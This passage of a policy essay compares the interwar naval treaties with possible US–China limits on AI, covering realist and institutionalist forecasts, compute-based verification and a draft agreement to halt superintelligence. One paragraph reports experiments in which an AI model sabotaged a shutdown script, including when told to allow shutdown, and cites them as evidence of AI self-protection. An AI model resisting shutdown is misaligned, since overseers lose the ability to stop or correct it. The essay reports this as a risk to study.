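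If the common limit for capital ships had been 525,000 tons, a later Japanese government could have added 210,000 tons, or six of the largest battleships the old treaty allowed, without breaking any rule. The United States could not have exceeded 525,000 tons in reply. Under the old treaty, Japan had to give two years' notice before it could add this tonnage. After the assassinations and purges of the early 1930s, nobody could be confident that the Japanese officials making the promise would still be in office to keep it.

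Britain proposed making the building programmes binding as a remedy, but Matsudaira did not think his government could accept that. If Japan meant to keep its fleet small, a binding programme would have required it to give up few ships. Either it wanted to keep the option of building more, or its leaders could not survive signing a smaller number. Captain Shimomura, whom the Japanese naval staff sent abroad in July 1934 to explain its views, supported the second explanation when he said that no delegate who accepted the existing ratio could go home to live. But Saito, the ambassador in Washington, told reporters that equality could come gradually as long as it was real and not theoretical, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation*. Distrust therefore explains why a vague assurance was not enough for the British and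 Americans, but not why Japan refused to give a firmer one.

### The missing settlement on China

The ship limits of 1922 came with agreements on bases, alliances and China. In June 1934, by contrast, the British and Americans told Matsudaira that they wanted to keep political questions out of the talks. They had chosen the technical strategy, one of Goldman's two.

Political questions came up anyway. In November Simon told Matsudaira that Japan was proposing to end the whole system on which peace in the Pacific depended. Matsudaira thought Japan would want to keep the freeze on bases, and said Japan would continue the Four-Power Treaty on the Pacific islands. The minutes record no similar offer on China.

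Hirota had also suggested non-aggression pacts. Neville Chamberlain, the British finance minister, took this up because he doubted that Britain could afford to defend itself against both Germany and Japan. Foreign Office officials warned that a pact would offend the United States and China and might look like consent to Japanese expansion. The exception was Craigie, who thought a pact might serve as "political camouflage" under which Japan could accept naval limits.

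According to the U.S. State Department's summary of the talks, Simon would not sign a pact without the United States, and he wanted to know whether Japan would give complete assurances about Chinese independence and open trade. The Americans wanted the pact to include China and to limit the use of force in another country's territory. Japan, whose army was occupying Manchuria, could hardly accept this. The *Minutes of fifteenth meeting of principal delegates to imperial conference* record that in 1937 Japan's ambassador in London was still wary of any pact that resembled the Nine-Power Treaty.

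Better diplomacy would not easily have produced the missing settlement, because the American and Japanese governments wanted incompatible things in China. This is also the most convincing reason they could not agree on a naval ratio. The United States would have had less need for a fleet that could cross the Pacific if it had been willing to leave East Asia to Japan, and Japan would have had less reason to fear that fleet if it had been willing to leave China alone. In 1922 neither government had to choose between its aims in China and a naval agreement, because Japan had promised to respect China and had not yet broken the promise.

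The old exchange of a ratio for a freeze on bases had also collapsed. Japan would no longer accept the ratio, and in 1936 the United States rejected a British proposal to renew the freeze. The Americans also had no fleet of half-built battleships to offer, as Hughes had. The U.S. Naval Institute history adds that leaders staked less of their prestige on these talks. Roosevelt sent an admiral and a diplomat, whereas Harding had sent his secretary of state.

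### The treaty of 1936 and its escape clauses

After Japan left, the State Department told Davis that American interest in the conference had lessened considerably. Roosevelt still hoped to keep the old tonnage totals, with an escape clause if Japan exceeded them, but only Britain and the United States were willing to continue them. The best available option was now Britain's proposal to limit only ship size and guns, which the Americans had disliked in 1934.

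France wanted even this treaty to wait until "general political questions" in Europe were settled, but Davis refused to sign on that condition. On 7 March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, which Germany had promised to keep demilitarised. Eighteen days later Britain, France and the United States signed anyway. Evidently, states could sometimes agree on naval limits without a political settlement, though these limits required much less of them than those of 1922. Italy told the others that it was staying out for political reasons but would give technical ones in public.

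Davis and Anthony Eden, the new British foreign secretary, also exchanged notes affirming that the American and British Commonwealth navies would remain equal. The only part of the 5:5:3 ratio that survived was thus the parity between two countries that did not expect to fight each other. Germany and the Soviet Union accepted the limits on ship size in separate agreements with Britain in 1937.

Governments soon began to use the escape clauses. The Office of the Historian's *Retention of naval tonnage* records that in 1936, months before the 1930 treaty expired, Britain, the United States and Japan all kept ships under its provisions, including the escalator clause. In 1937 Japan refused the 1936 treaty's 14-inch limit on battleship guns, so the limit for the treaty's members returned to 16 inches. Japan also rejected American, British and French proposals to exchange information about new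 ships. The proposals appear in the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941*. On 30 June 1938 the United States, Britain and France raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

The encyclopedia entry *London Naval Treaties* slightly overstates the case in calling the 1936 treaty powerless without Japan, Germany and Italy, because the treaty did affect the ships its members built. Britain designed the *King George V* class for 14-inch guns and kept them after the limit rose, because redesigning the ships would have taken another 18 months. The United States gave its two *North Carolina*-class battleships 16-inch guns, but their armour could not withstand shells of that size. Realists can fairly say that the limit weakened the countries that observed it and had no effect on Japan.

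Institutionalists can point out that the three members consulted one another and raised the limits together, years after the original bargain had collapsed. But Hall writes that Anglo-American hostility was already fading by 1936 because both countries faced the same threats. They would probably have avoided a race against each other without a treaty, so their cooperation is weak evidence that such rules can restrain rivals. The escalator clause did let the members respond to Japan without abandoning the treaty, but they knew very little about the ship they were responding to, and the new limit was still about 19,000 tons below the *Yamato*.

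## The realist forecast for AI arms control

In 2026, as the American and Chinese governments began to discuss the dangers of AI, several American writers cited earlier arms treaties as a reason not to agree to limits on AI systems or on compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run them. Their argument is largely the realist one about navies, applied to a rival that is behind the United States but may catch up.

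Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest realist case against AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge also criticises the naval treaties, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that the law will make American companies obey the rules while the Communist Party lets Chinese ones ignore them. They also argue that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems) and in the hardware that runs them. They want the United States and its allies to develop AI as quickly as possible and to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people.

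The R Street Institute, an American think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China* a week before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The paper is friendlier to diplomacy, supporting talks and a crisis channel like the Cold War hotline, but it opposes binding limits. It describes two ways such limits fail. Japan openly left the Washington treaty while its former partners remained constrained, and the Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history.

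The case against signing depends on four premises:

1. The United States and China have opposed political aims, so neither would accept a limit that mattered.
2. American companies would obey an agreement and Chinese companies would not.
3. Neither government could check what the other was doing.
4. Limits help whoever is behind.

Unequal compliance does much less harm if cheating is visible, because the United States could then drop the limits too. The case is therefore weaker if either the second or the third premise is wrong.

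### What Japan did after 1934

Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, but the treaty limits bound it until the end of 1936. Although it exceeded some of them before then, it began the *Yamato* only after they had expired. R Street misdates these events when it writes that Japan withdrew in 1934 and "began unrestricted construction".

The old totals expired for every navy on the same day, so the other navies were not left to follow them alone either. The best evidence for R Street's claim is the 1936 treaty, whose limits weakened some American and British battleships. But its members signed it after Japan had walked out, and they loosened it within about two years.

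Japan's rivals had two years' warning that it would leave the naval treaty. If they were unprepared in 1937, it was because they had responded slowly, not because the treaty had concealed anything. R Street says that both treaties failed because verification was difficult and states could defect with little consequence. Difficult verification explains the Soviet case, since the 1972 biological weapons convention provided for no inspectors, but it had almost nothing to do with Japan's exit, which its ambassador announced in writing. The naval example is a better guide to AI than the biological one if a forbidden AI project would be as hard to hide as a battleship, but not if it could be hidden as easily as a laboratory.

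Dodge and Hochberg rely more on the Treaty of Versailles and on Soviet violations. They acknowledge that other governments knew Germany was cheating and lacked the will to act. That is a good reason to doubt that violations would be punished, but it does not show that they would go undetected. They also cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. This is a reason to be wary of sharing AI technology, but a treaty that only limited AI development would not require sharing it.

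### Opposed aims and a shared danger

Dodge and Hochberg follow Gray in arguing that technology races are about politics. They say China is planning an invasion of Taiwan and that its goals for the world order are fundamentally at odds with American ones. No treaty on AI would remove that conflict.

It is less clear that China wants a treaty in order to exploit it. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, also opposes an early agreement but describes Chinese motives in nearly the opposite way. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that Beijing is extremely sceptical of arms control. Chinese military strategists have described it as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and have said that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Mark Beall, a former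 Pentagon AI official, heard the same view in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls mentioning American and Soviet nuclear coordination to a Chinese counterpart, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

China's response to a proposed slowdown in September 2026 also fits McGuire's account better. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and China's commerce ministry condemned his essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts told the Global Times that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). If China mainly wanted to slow the leader, it might have welcomed the idea, although Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful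 chips, so the plan would have slowed China too.

States with opposed aims can still reach an agreement if they face the same danger. McGuire himself points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The crisis had frightened both governments, though they remained enemies.

An AI system that escaped human control could be a danger of this kind. Dodge and Hochberg cite experiments from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as evidence that AI systems are beginning to act to protect themselves. A Chinese system that acted to protect itself would threaten China too, which gives Beijing a reason for restraint that their argument leaves out.

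The Deadlock game shows how much this could matter. Mutual restraint is worth 2 to each side, a race is worth 3, and building while the other holds back is worth 4. Suppose that if either side builds, a disaster leaves both with nothing with probability *q*. A race is then worth 3(1 − *q*), which falls below 2 once *q* exceeds one-third, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Building alone is worth 4(1 − *q*), which falls below 2 once *q* exceeds one-half. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will. If the disaster is worth −6 instead of 0, the thresholds fall to one-ninth and one-fifth.

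The numbers are invented, but they show that a shared danger can make restraint attractive to rivals who still want incompatible things. But both governments have to believe in the danger, and each may trust its own laboratories more than the other's. McGuire thinks China's AI policy mostly reflects fear of falling further behind. Beall found that many Chinese officials did understand the shared threat, and the newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February 2026. Such statements are encouraging but easy to make.

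### How tightly rules bind American companies

The American government has placed few limits on AI companies so far. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls this a conscious decision. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. On 2 June the president signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the companies' cooperation that "everything has been voluntary", in an interview quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

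American agencies do not always enforce their rules. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce certain new requirements in its rule on AI exports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, cites reports that the department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The reports say the pause came after the top lawyer at Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, contacted the department. The department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies only in late November, after the reports appeared.

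A realist can reply that a president may relax an export rule at will, whereas a ratified treaty would have the force of law. American companies also obey when the government insists. Dodge and Hochberg describe a June 2026 letter in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic, in vague terms, to treat its newest models as subject to export controls. Anthropic then withdrew them from public release. The premise that American companies would comply is therefore plausible, but it depends on their government wanting them to. The same is largely true of Chinese companies, since Beijing can control them when it chooses.

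The naval version of this premise also depended on underbuilding, which makes the comparison with AI weak. The United States fell below its treaty limits because Congress would not pay for ships. American AI companies raise most of their own money and are eager to spend it. Ferguson considers a case in which four of them invest $4 trillion to $9 trillion over five years. If a treaty capped their compute, these companies would probably build up to the cap.

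Public opposition could change that. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 per cent of Americans said AI needed regulation, and reports that in 2025 local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion. If such campaigns kept growing in the United States but not in China, the realist complaint about democracies would become much more persuasive.

### Counting chips and judging models

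Dodge and Hochberg think that verifying AI limits would be almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. (They note that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the part of the article that contains this argument, and that they edited it.) R Street adds that the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, is a poor measure of what the model can do, and concludes that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage.

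The naval limits of 1922 were workable because anyone could count battleships, even though foreign navies could not measure tonnage. An AI treaty might similarly limit large data centres or advanced chips, which researchers have proposed ways to count, instead of trying to measure how capable each model is.

The claim that nobody can inspect or cap compute is also in some tension with the policy Dodge and Hochberg recommend. To deny China compute, American officials have to know where advanced chips go and who uses them. The export rule of November 2026 already requires companies to find out whether a foreign data centre supplies significant compute to Chinese firms. If officials can enforce that rule, they must be able to monitor some of what a treaty would limit.

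Denial is still easier than verification. American officials can restrict sales from a few suppliers without knowing what happens inside Chinese laboratories, whereas a treaty would also have to cover chips that China makes itself. Export controls also help even when enforcement is imperfect. Stopping only half of all smuggling still slows China down, but a treaty under which half of all violations go undetected might leave the United States worse off than having no treaty.

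McGuire's position on verification is harder to follow. He writes that any agreement China signed now would be impossible to verify, but that China would comply with one signed after the American lead had grown, for fear that superior American AI would detect violations. If better AI can solve the problem, verification is a technical difficulty that may diminish rather than a permanent obstacle to a treaty.

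### Who gains when both sides slow down

McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI. Whether an agreement would help China catch up depends on the kind of limit it sets. The table assumes that both countries normally advance at the same speed.

| Agreement | What happens to an eight-month American lead |
|---|---|
| Both stop at the same level of capability | China reaches that level and the lead disappears |
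| Both advance at half speed | China needs 16 months to reach the present American level |
| Both pause for a year | The lead is still eight months when they resume |
| The United States pauses for a year and China secretly continues | China finishes four months ahead |

Dodge and Hochberg are therefore right about a common ceiling and about an agreement on which China cheats. They are wrong if they mean that any slowdown favours the side that is behind. When both sides keep an agreement to go more slowly, the leader stays ahead for longer. (A follower that can copy the leader's work does better than the table suggests. Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western ones.)

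An AI agreement that sets a common ceiling resembles the common upper limit that Japan demanded in 1934, while one that preserves the American lead resembles the 5:5:3 ratio. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Japan's government had taken the same position by 1934. China may therefore be least likely to sign the agreements that would suit the United States best.

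The United States could also benefit from an agreement that helped China. Ferguson compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and thinks Xi may fear an American cyberattack that China could not resist. China might respond by trying to take control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. On this view, the United States could gain by accepting a smaller lead if that made such a crisis less likely. This scenario is speculative, but any plan to widen the lead has to account for it.

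### The compute lead as a bargaining chip

China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, according to McGuire. Chinese companies have had access to much more than this because they also buy, smuggle or rent American chips. Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, and estimates how the gap would change under two American policies.

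| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allow China to rent compute through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and remote access | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

American policy makes a large difference in 2027. By 2030 the result depends heavily on China, since even strict controls leave only a fivefold gap if Chinese chipmaking does well.

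American policy has also changed direction several times. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption against exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China with case-by-case review. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) defended looser controls by arguing that AI progress had levelled off, but much stronger models appeared within months. In these deals the United States gave up part of its lead for money without getting any limits on Chinese AI.

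The US government tightened its chip export controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, from which chips might reach Chinese users.

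Proposals for what to do with the lead vary widely. Dodge and Hochberg would keep it rather than negotiate over it. McGuire would extend it to 18 or 24 months with tighter controls, then negotiate once China was worried enough to accept limits. Salib and Goldstein would threaten to slow China's development unless it agreed to a mutual slowdown.

The Washington conference offers some support for bargaining. Hughes traded away unfinished ships while Britain and Japan still feared that Congress would pay for them, and by the 1930s the United States had no comparable threat. The American lead in compute may also shrink. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite estimates that American control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. If the lead does shrink, the United States can probably get more for it now than later. Export controls are in some ways a better bargaining chip than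 warships, because a government can relax them in stages and tighten them again if the other side cheats. But the ability to tighten them again also makes an American promise to relax them less valuable to China.

The comparison has a serious weakness, though. Hughes gave up little by offering to scrap the ships, because Congress might never have paid to finish them. American companies want to use their compute, which earns them money and adds to national power. By limiting it, the United States would give up far more than it did in 1921, so it would need a much better bargain or a much greater fear of the race.

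### What realism predicts

If treaties mainly reflect power and interests, the first agreements between the United States and China should be vague. After the May 2026 summit, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). This fits the prediction, but institutionalists would also expect rivals to start modestly.

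Realists should expect the United States and China to agree to specific limits only on things that neither wants to build. In 2024 the two governments agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks that giving AI this decision is probably the only military use of AI that both would willingly give up. An agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would also fit the prediction, because it would mostly restrict people outside the two governments. The prediction would be wrong if either government gave up a large training project or data centre that it would otherwise have completed.

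Once limits exist, realists should expect accusations of cheating but few penalties. Britain ignored the overweight *Gorizia* because it wanted better relations with Italy, and the United States would also have other interests to protect. Ferguson notes that China has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. Rhodium Group expects that fear of Chinese retaliation will help keep the United States from fully enforcing strict export controls. The same fear could discourage the United States from punishing a treaty violation.

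Finally, realists would expect a party to leave when its aims change or when it thinks it would do better without limits. Relative positions could change much faster in AI than they did between navies. In Rhodium's strict scenario, rapid growth in Chinese chipmaking cuts the American advantage from 12 times to 5 times in three years. The 1922 treaty's two-year notice period would also be dangerously long for AI. If the United States stopped advancing for two years while China secretly continued at its normal speed, China would turn an eight-month deficit into a 16-month lead. A shorter notice period would reduce that risk but give the other side less time to prepare for an open exit like Japan's.

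## The institutionalist forecast for AI arms control

An institutionalist could accept most of the realist forecast for the next few years. Both schools expect rivals to begin with vague promises, and both expect a government to leave an agreement once its aims change. They disagree about what can happen in between. If Keohane and Martin are right, the United States and China become likelier to agree on real limits, and to keep them, when:

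- both governments fear the same outcome;
- each can discover a breach soon enough to respond;
- neither has to expose its secrets to reassure the other.

All three conditions held for battleships in 1922. The naval powers feared the cost of a race, battleships took years to build, and foreigners could count them without going aboard. It is unclear how far the two governments share a fear about AI, and the other two conditions depend on monitoring methods that engineers are still developing.

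Any agreement would probably last only while both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race. That preference is most likely to change because one government comes to believe it can win outright. Mark Daley, a Canadian professor who works on AI and strategy, similarly argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that if a lead in AI could bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would have little reason to warn its rival about its progress. Agreement is more plausible while neither side is sure that a lead would last.

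So far, the evidence of fear is stronger inside the AI industry than in the U.S. or Chinese government. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking Washington to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Like the steel executives who supported naval limits in 1921, they were asking for something that could cost their employers business. Their request fits the institutionalist argument, because governments need some way to monitor and slow development before they can credibly promise to do it. But Borah's campaign succeeded only after Harding stopped resisting it, and in September President Trump was still publicly rejecting AI guardrails while his officials discussed them with China, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly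 talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

### Notices and talks before limits

Rivals who cannot yet verify arms limits can still promise to keep each other informed. Neither loses much if the other breaks such a promise, which is why Jervis favoured small steps. The Cold War rivals roughly moved from communication to limits, setting up a hotline in 1963 and limiting missile launchers in 1972. The naval powers did the reverse, agreeing to their deepest limits in 1922 and their most detailed rules for notifying each other in 1936. AI projects are harder to count than battleships, so AI rivals would probably follow the Cold War order and agree to share information before they agree to limits.

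American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs, China saw the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The agreement on human control of nuclear weapons followed later that year. But the Geneva channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts. This matters for institutionalist theory because it relies on repeated dealings, which require channels that outlast the officials who run them.

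Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart AI talks, and Treasury Secretary Bessent took charge of the American side. Before the first round, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to solve no major problems but to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). According to Lim and Kok (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*), officials proposed in September that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

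After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed on the term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls the dialogue the "AI Dialogue". More seriously, nobody outside the talks knows which incidents count or what each side must report, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

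The accounts of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | A session by November | A session in November |
| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military AI, November | Humans must take part in military decisions | Not mentioned |
| AI safety in general, November | Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation | Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for human control of AI |

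Bessent made the American claim about military AI in a television interview the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official English report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only Xi's general appeal for human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds that Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as fields for closer cooperation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning about regulation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum safeguards.

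Bessent also described the military understanding in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no major operation should start without a human. An air-defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles might break the first rule but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Until they do, neither can show that the other has broken it.

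The incident channel is more promising because it could give a government information it would otherwise lack. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into an American power network, and American officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that China ordered an attack. They expect China to report 80 per cent of accidents through the channel, and also to use it to pass off 40 per cent of attacks as accidents. A report of an accident would lower their estimate to about 43 per cent, while silence would raise it to about 82 per cent.

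But if China described every attack as an accident, a report would raise the estimate to 65 per cent, and the channel would do more harm than good. Reports have to be harder for an attacker to make than for an honest government. One way would be to include enough technical detail for the other side to stop the agent.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the United States and China need to talk regularly before an emergency occurs. The record so far gives their argument a little support. The United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit, yet the leaders still met there and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But they also had a trade truce to preserve, so the meetings do not show that AI talks could survive a serious quarrel without that incentive.

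### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed proposal for limits comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict AI training until researchers had learned to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues think this might take decades.

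Their draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval. DeepSeek's R1 model used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would ban a new run of that size. Companies could keep using existing models. In this respect the draft resembles the building holiday of 1922.

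To enforce the limits, the coalition would first find existing AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, inspections, intelligence and tips from insiders. It would track new chips from the few factories that make them, then monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an advanced Nvidia chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

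The draft concentrates on chips because a large cluster could finish a forbidden training run within days. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, sixteen of them would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A thousand, costing roughly $31 million at the same price, would take less than twelve days. A government that detected such a run might have less than two weeks to respond, whereas a navy had years, so monitors need to find the hidden chips before the run starts.

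The limits on operations would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a company could train a model as capable as R1 without exceeding the upper limit after about 15 months. A run small enough to need no approval could match the largest run the draft originally allowed after a little over four years.

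The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so Scher and colleagues think interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers could uncover much of the forbidden work. This is the hardest part of the proposal to accept. The naval treaties let designers improve their ships within the limits, and no foreign official questioned them about their research.

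Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, might expose sensitive information, and would leave in place chips that a country could quickly turn to forbidden uses. They also accept that neither government is yet worried enough to sign. They propose building up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, as institutionalists would expect.

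Other countries could also undermine the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US–Chinese halt without global enforcement would probably delay a third developer by only a couple of years. The naval powers addressed a similar problem in 1930 with the escalator clause. The 2025 draft would instead use export controls, sanctions and, if those failed, more forceful measures to stop outsiders. An escalator clause would be easier to negotiate, but it would permit the systems the draft is meant to prevent.

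### What each check can reveal

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) was an early assessment of whether governments could verify compliance with limits on AI. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had managed. The preparation included developing ways to check chips without exposing private information, and building a partial monitoring system that governments could quickly complete if they later wanted a full one.

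Later researchers have filled in some of the details. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Most of the necessary technology still had to be built or tested against determined cheats. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars et al., 2026) tries to measure how intensive verification was in past arms treaties, so that designers of AI agreements can compare their proposals with what governments once accepted.

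| Check | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres and roughly how hard they are working | What the chips are computing, and chips spread over small sites |
| Factory and sales records | How many new chips exist and who bought them | Older, smuggled or secretly made chips |
| Inspections of data centres | Whether the declared chips are present | Undeclared sites |
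| Records produced by the chips | How much computing a training run used | Chips outside the system, falsified records and more efficient methods |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |
| Tests of finished models | Some dangerous abilities | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out, and models they never receive |

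Several incomplete checks can work well together. If three independent checks each have a 40 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78 per cent. But a government that hides a project from one check will usually try to hide it from the others too, so the checks are unlikely to be fully independent.

### Daley's three warnings

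Daley considers a weaker agreement than the 2025 draft. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body check the records, but they could still build whatever they liked. Each would gain some protection against surprise. Even this agreement could run into trouble because, in Daley's view, solving one verification problem may make another worse.

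Daley begins with Coe and Vaynman's finding that access which reassures one side can expose the other. A data centre that trains commercial models may also do intelligence or military work. An inspector checking one training run could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips and where the bottlenecks are.

Better technology does not necessarily remove this danger. An AI system that is good at spotting forbidden training in records will also be good at extracting other secrets from them. Even summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its equipment is. A cautious government also has to consider what its rival might learn from the same records in a few years with better AI.

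Finally, politicians decide how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither government based its number on science alone. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the treaty.

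These problems may form a loop. A government that fears spying restricts access, which makes its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents in the rival country use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which make the first government fear spying more.

The loop is plausible, but governments have sometimes escaped it. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish, with little disruption, between two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which a treaty banned. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls filterability. Monitoring should show whether a country is complying and reveal as little else as possible, and the inspected country should be able to check what information left the site. Researchers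 have reduced leaks of extra information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work against a hostile government.

Daley also recommends that experts from both countries test monitoring methods before their governments take fixed positions. An international scientific group did this for nuclear tests and developed ideas that were later used in a comprehensive test-ban treaty. The group worked for two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

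### Software, speed and private companies

Limits on chips and data centres would partly meet Dodge and Hochberg's objection that governments cannot count AI. A treaty could use them to slow the training of stronger models, but they would not help much in getting rid of existing ones. In 1922 foreign observers could watch a navy break up a battleship, whereas a company that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy.

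Counting chips may also become less useful. Daley notes that some models gain new abilities when they use more computing to answer a question, without a new training run. An agreement that limited only training would not cover these gains. Monitors could also watch how companies use finished models, but they would then have to inspect ordinary business activity, which would put commercial secrets at greater risk.

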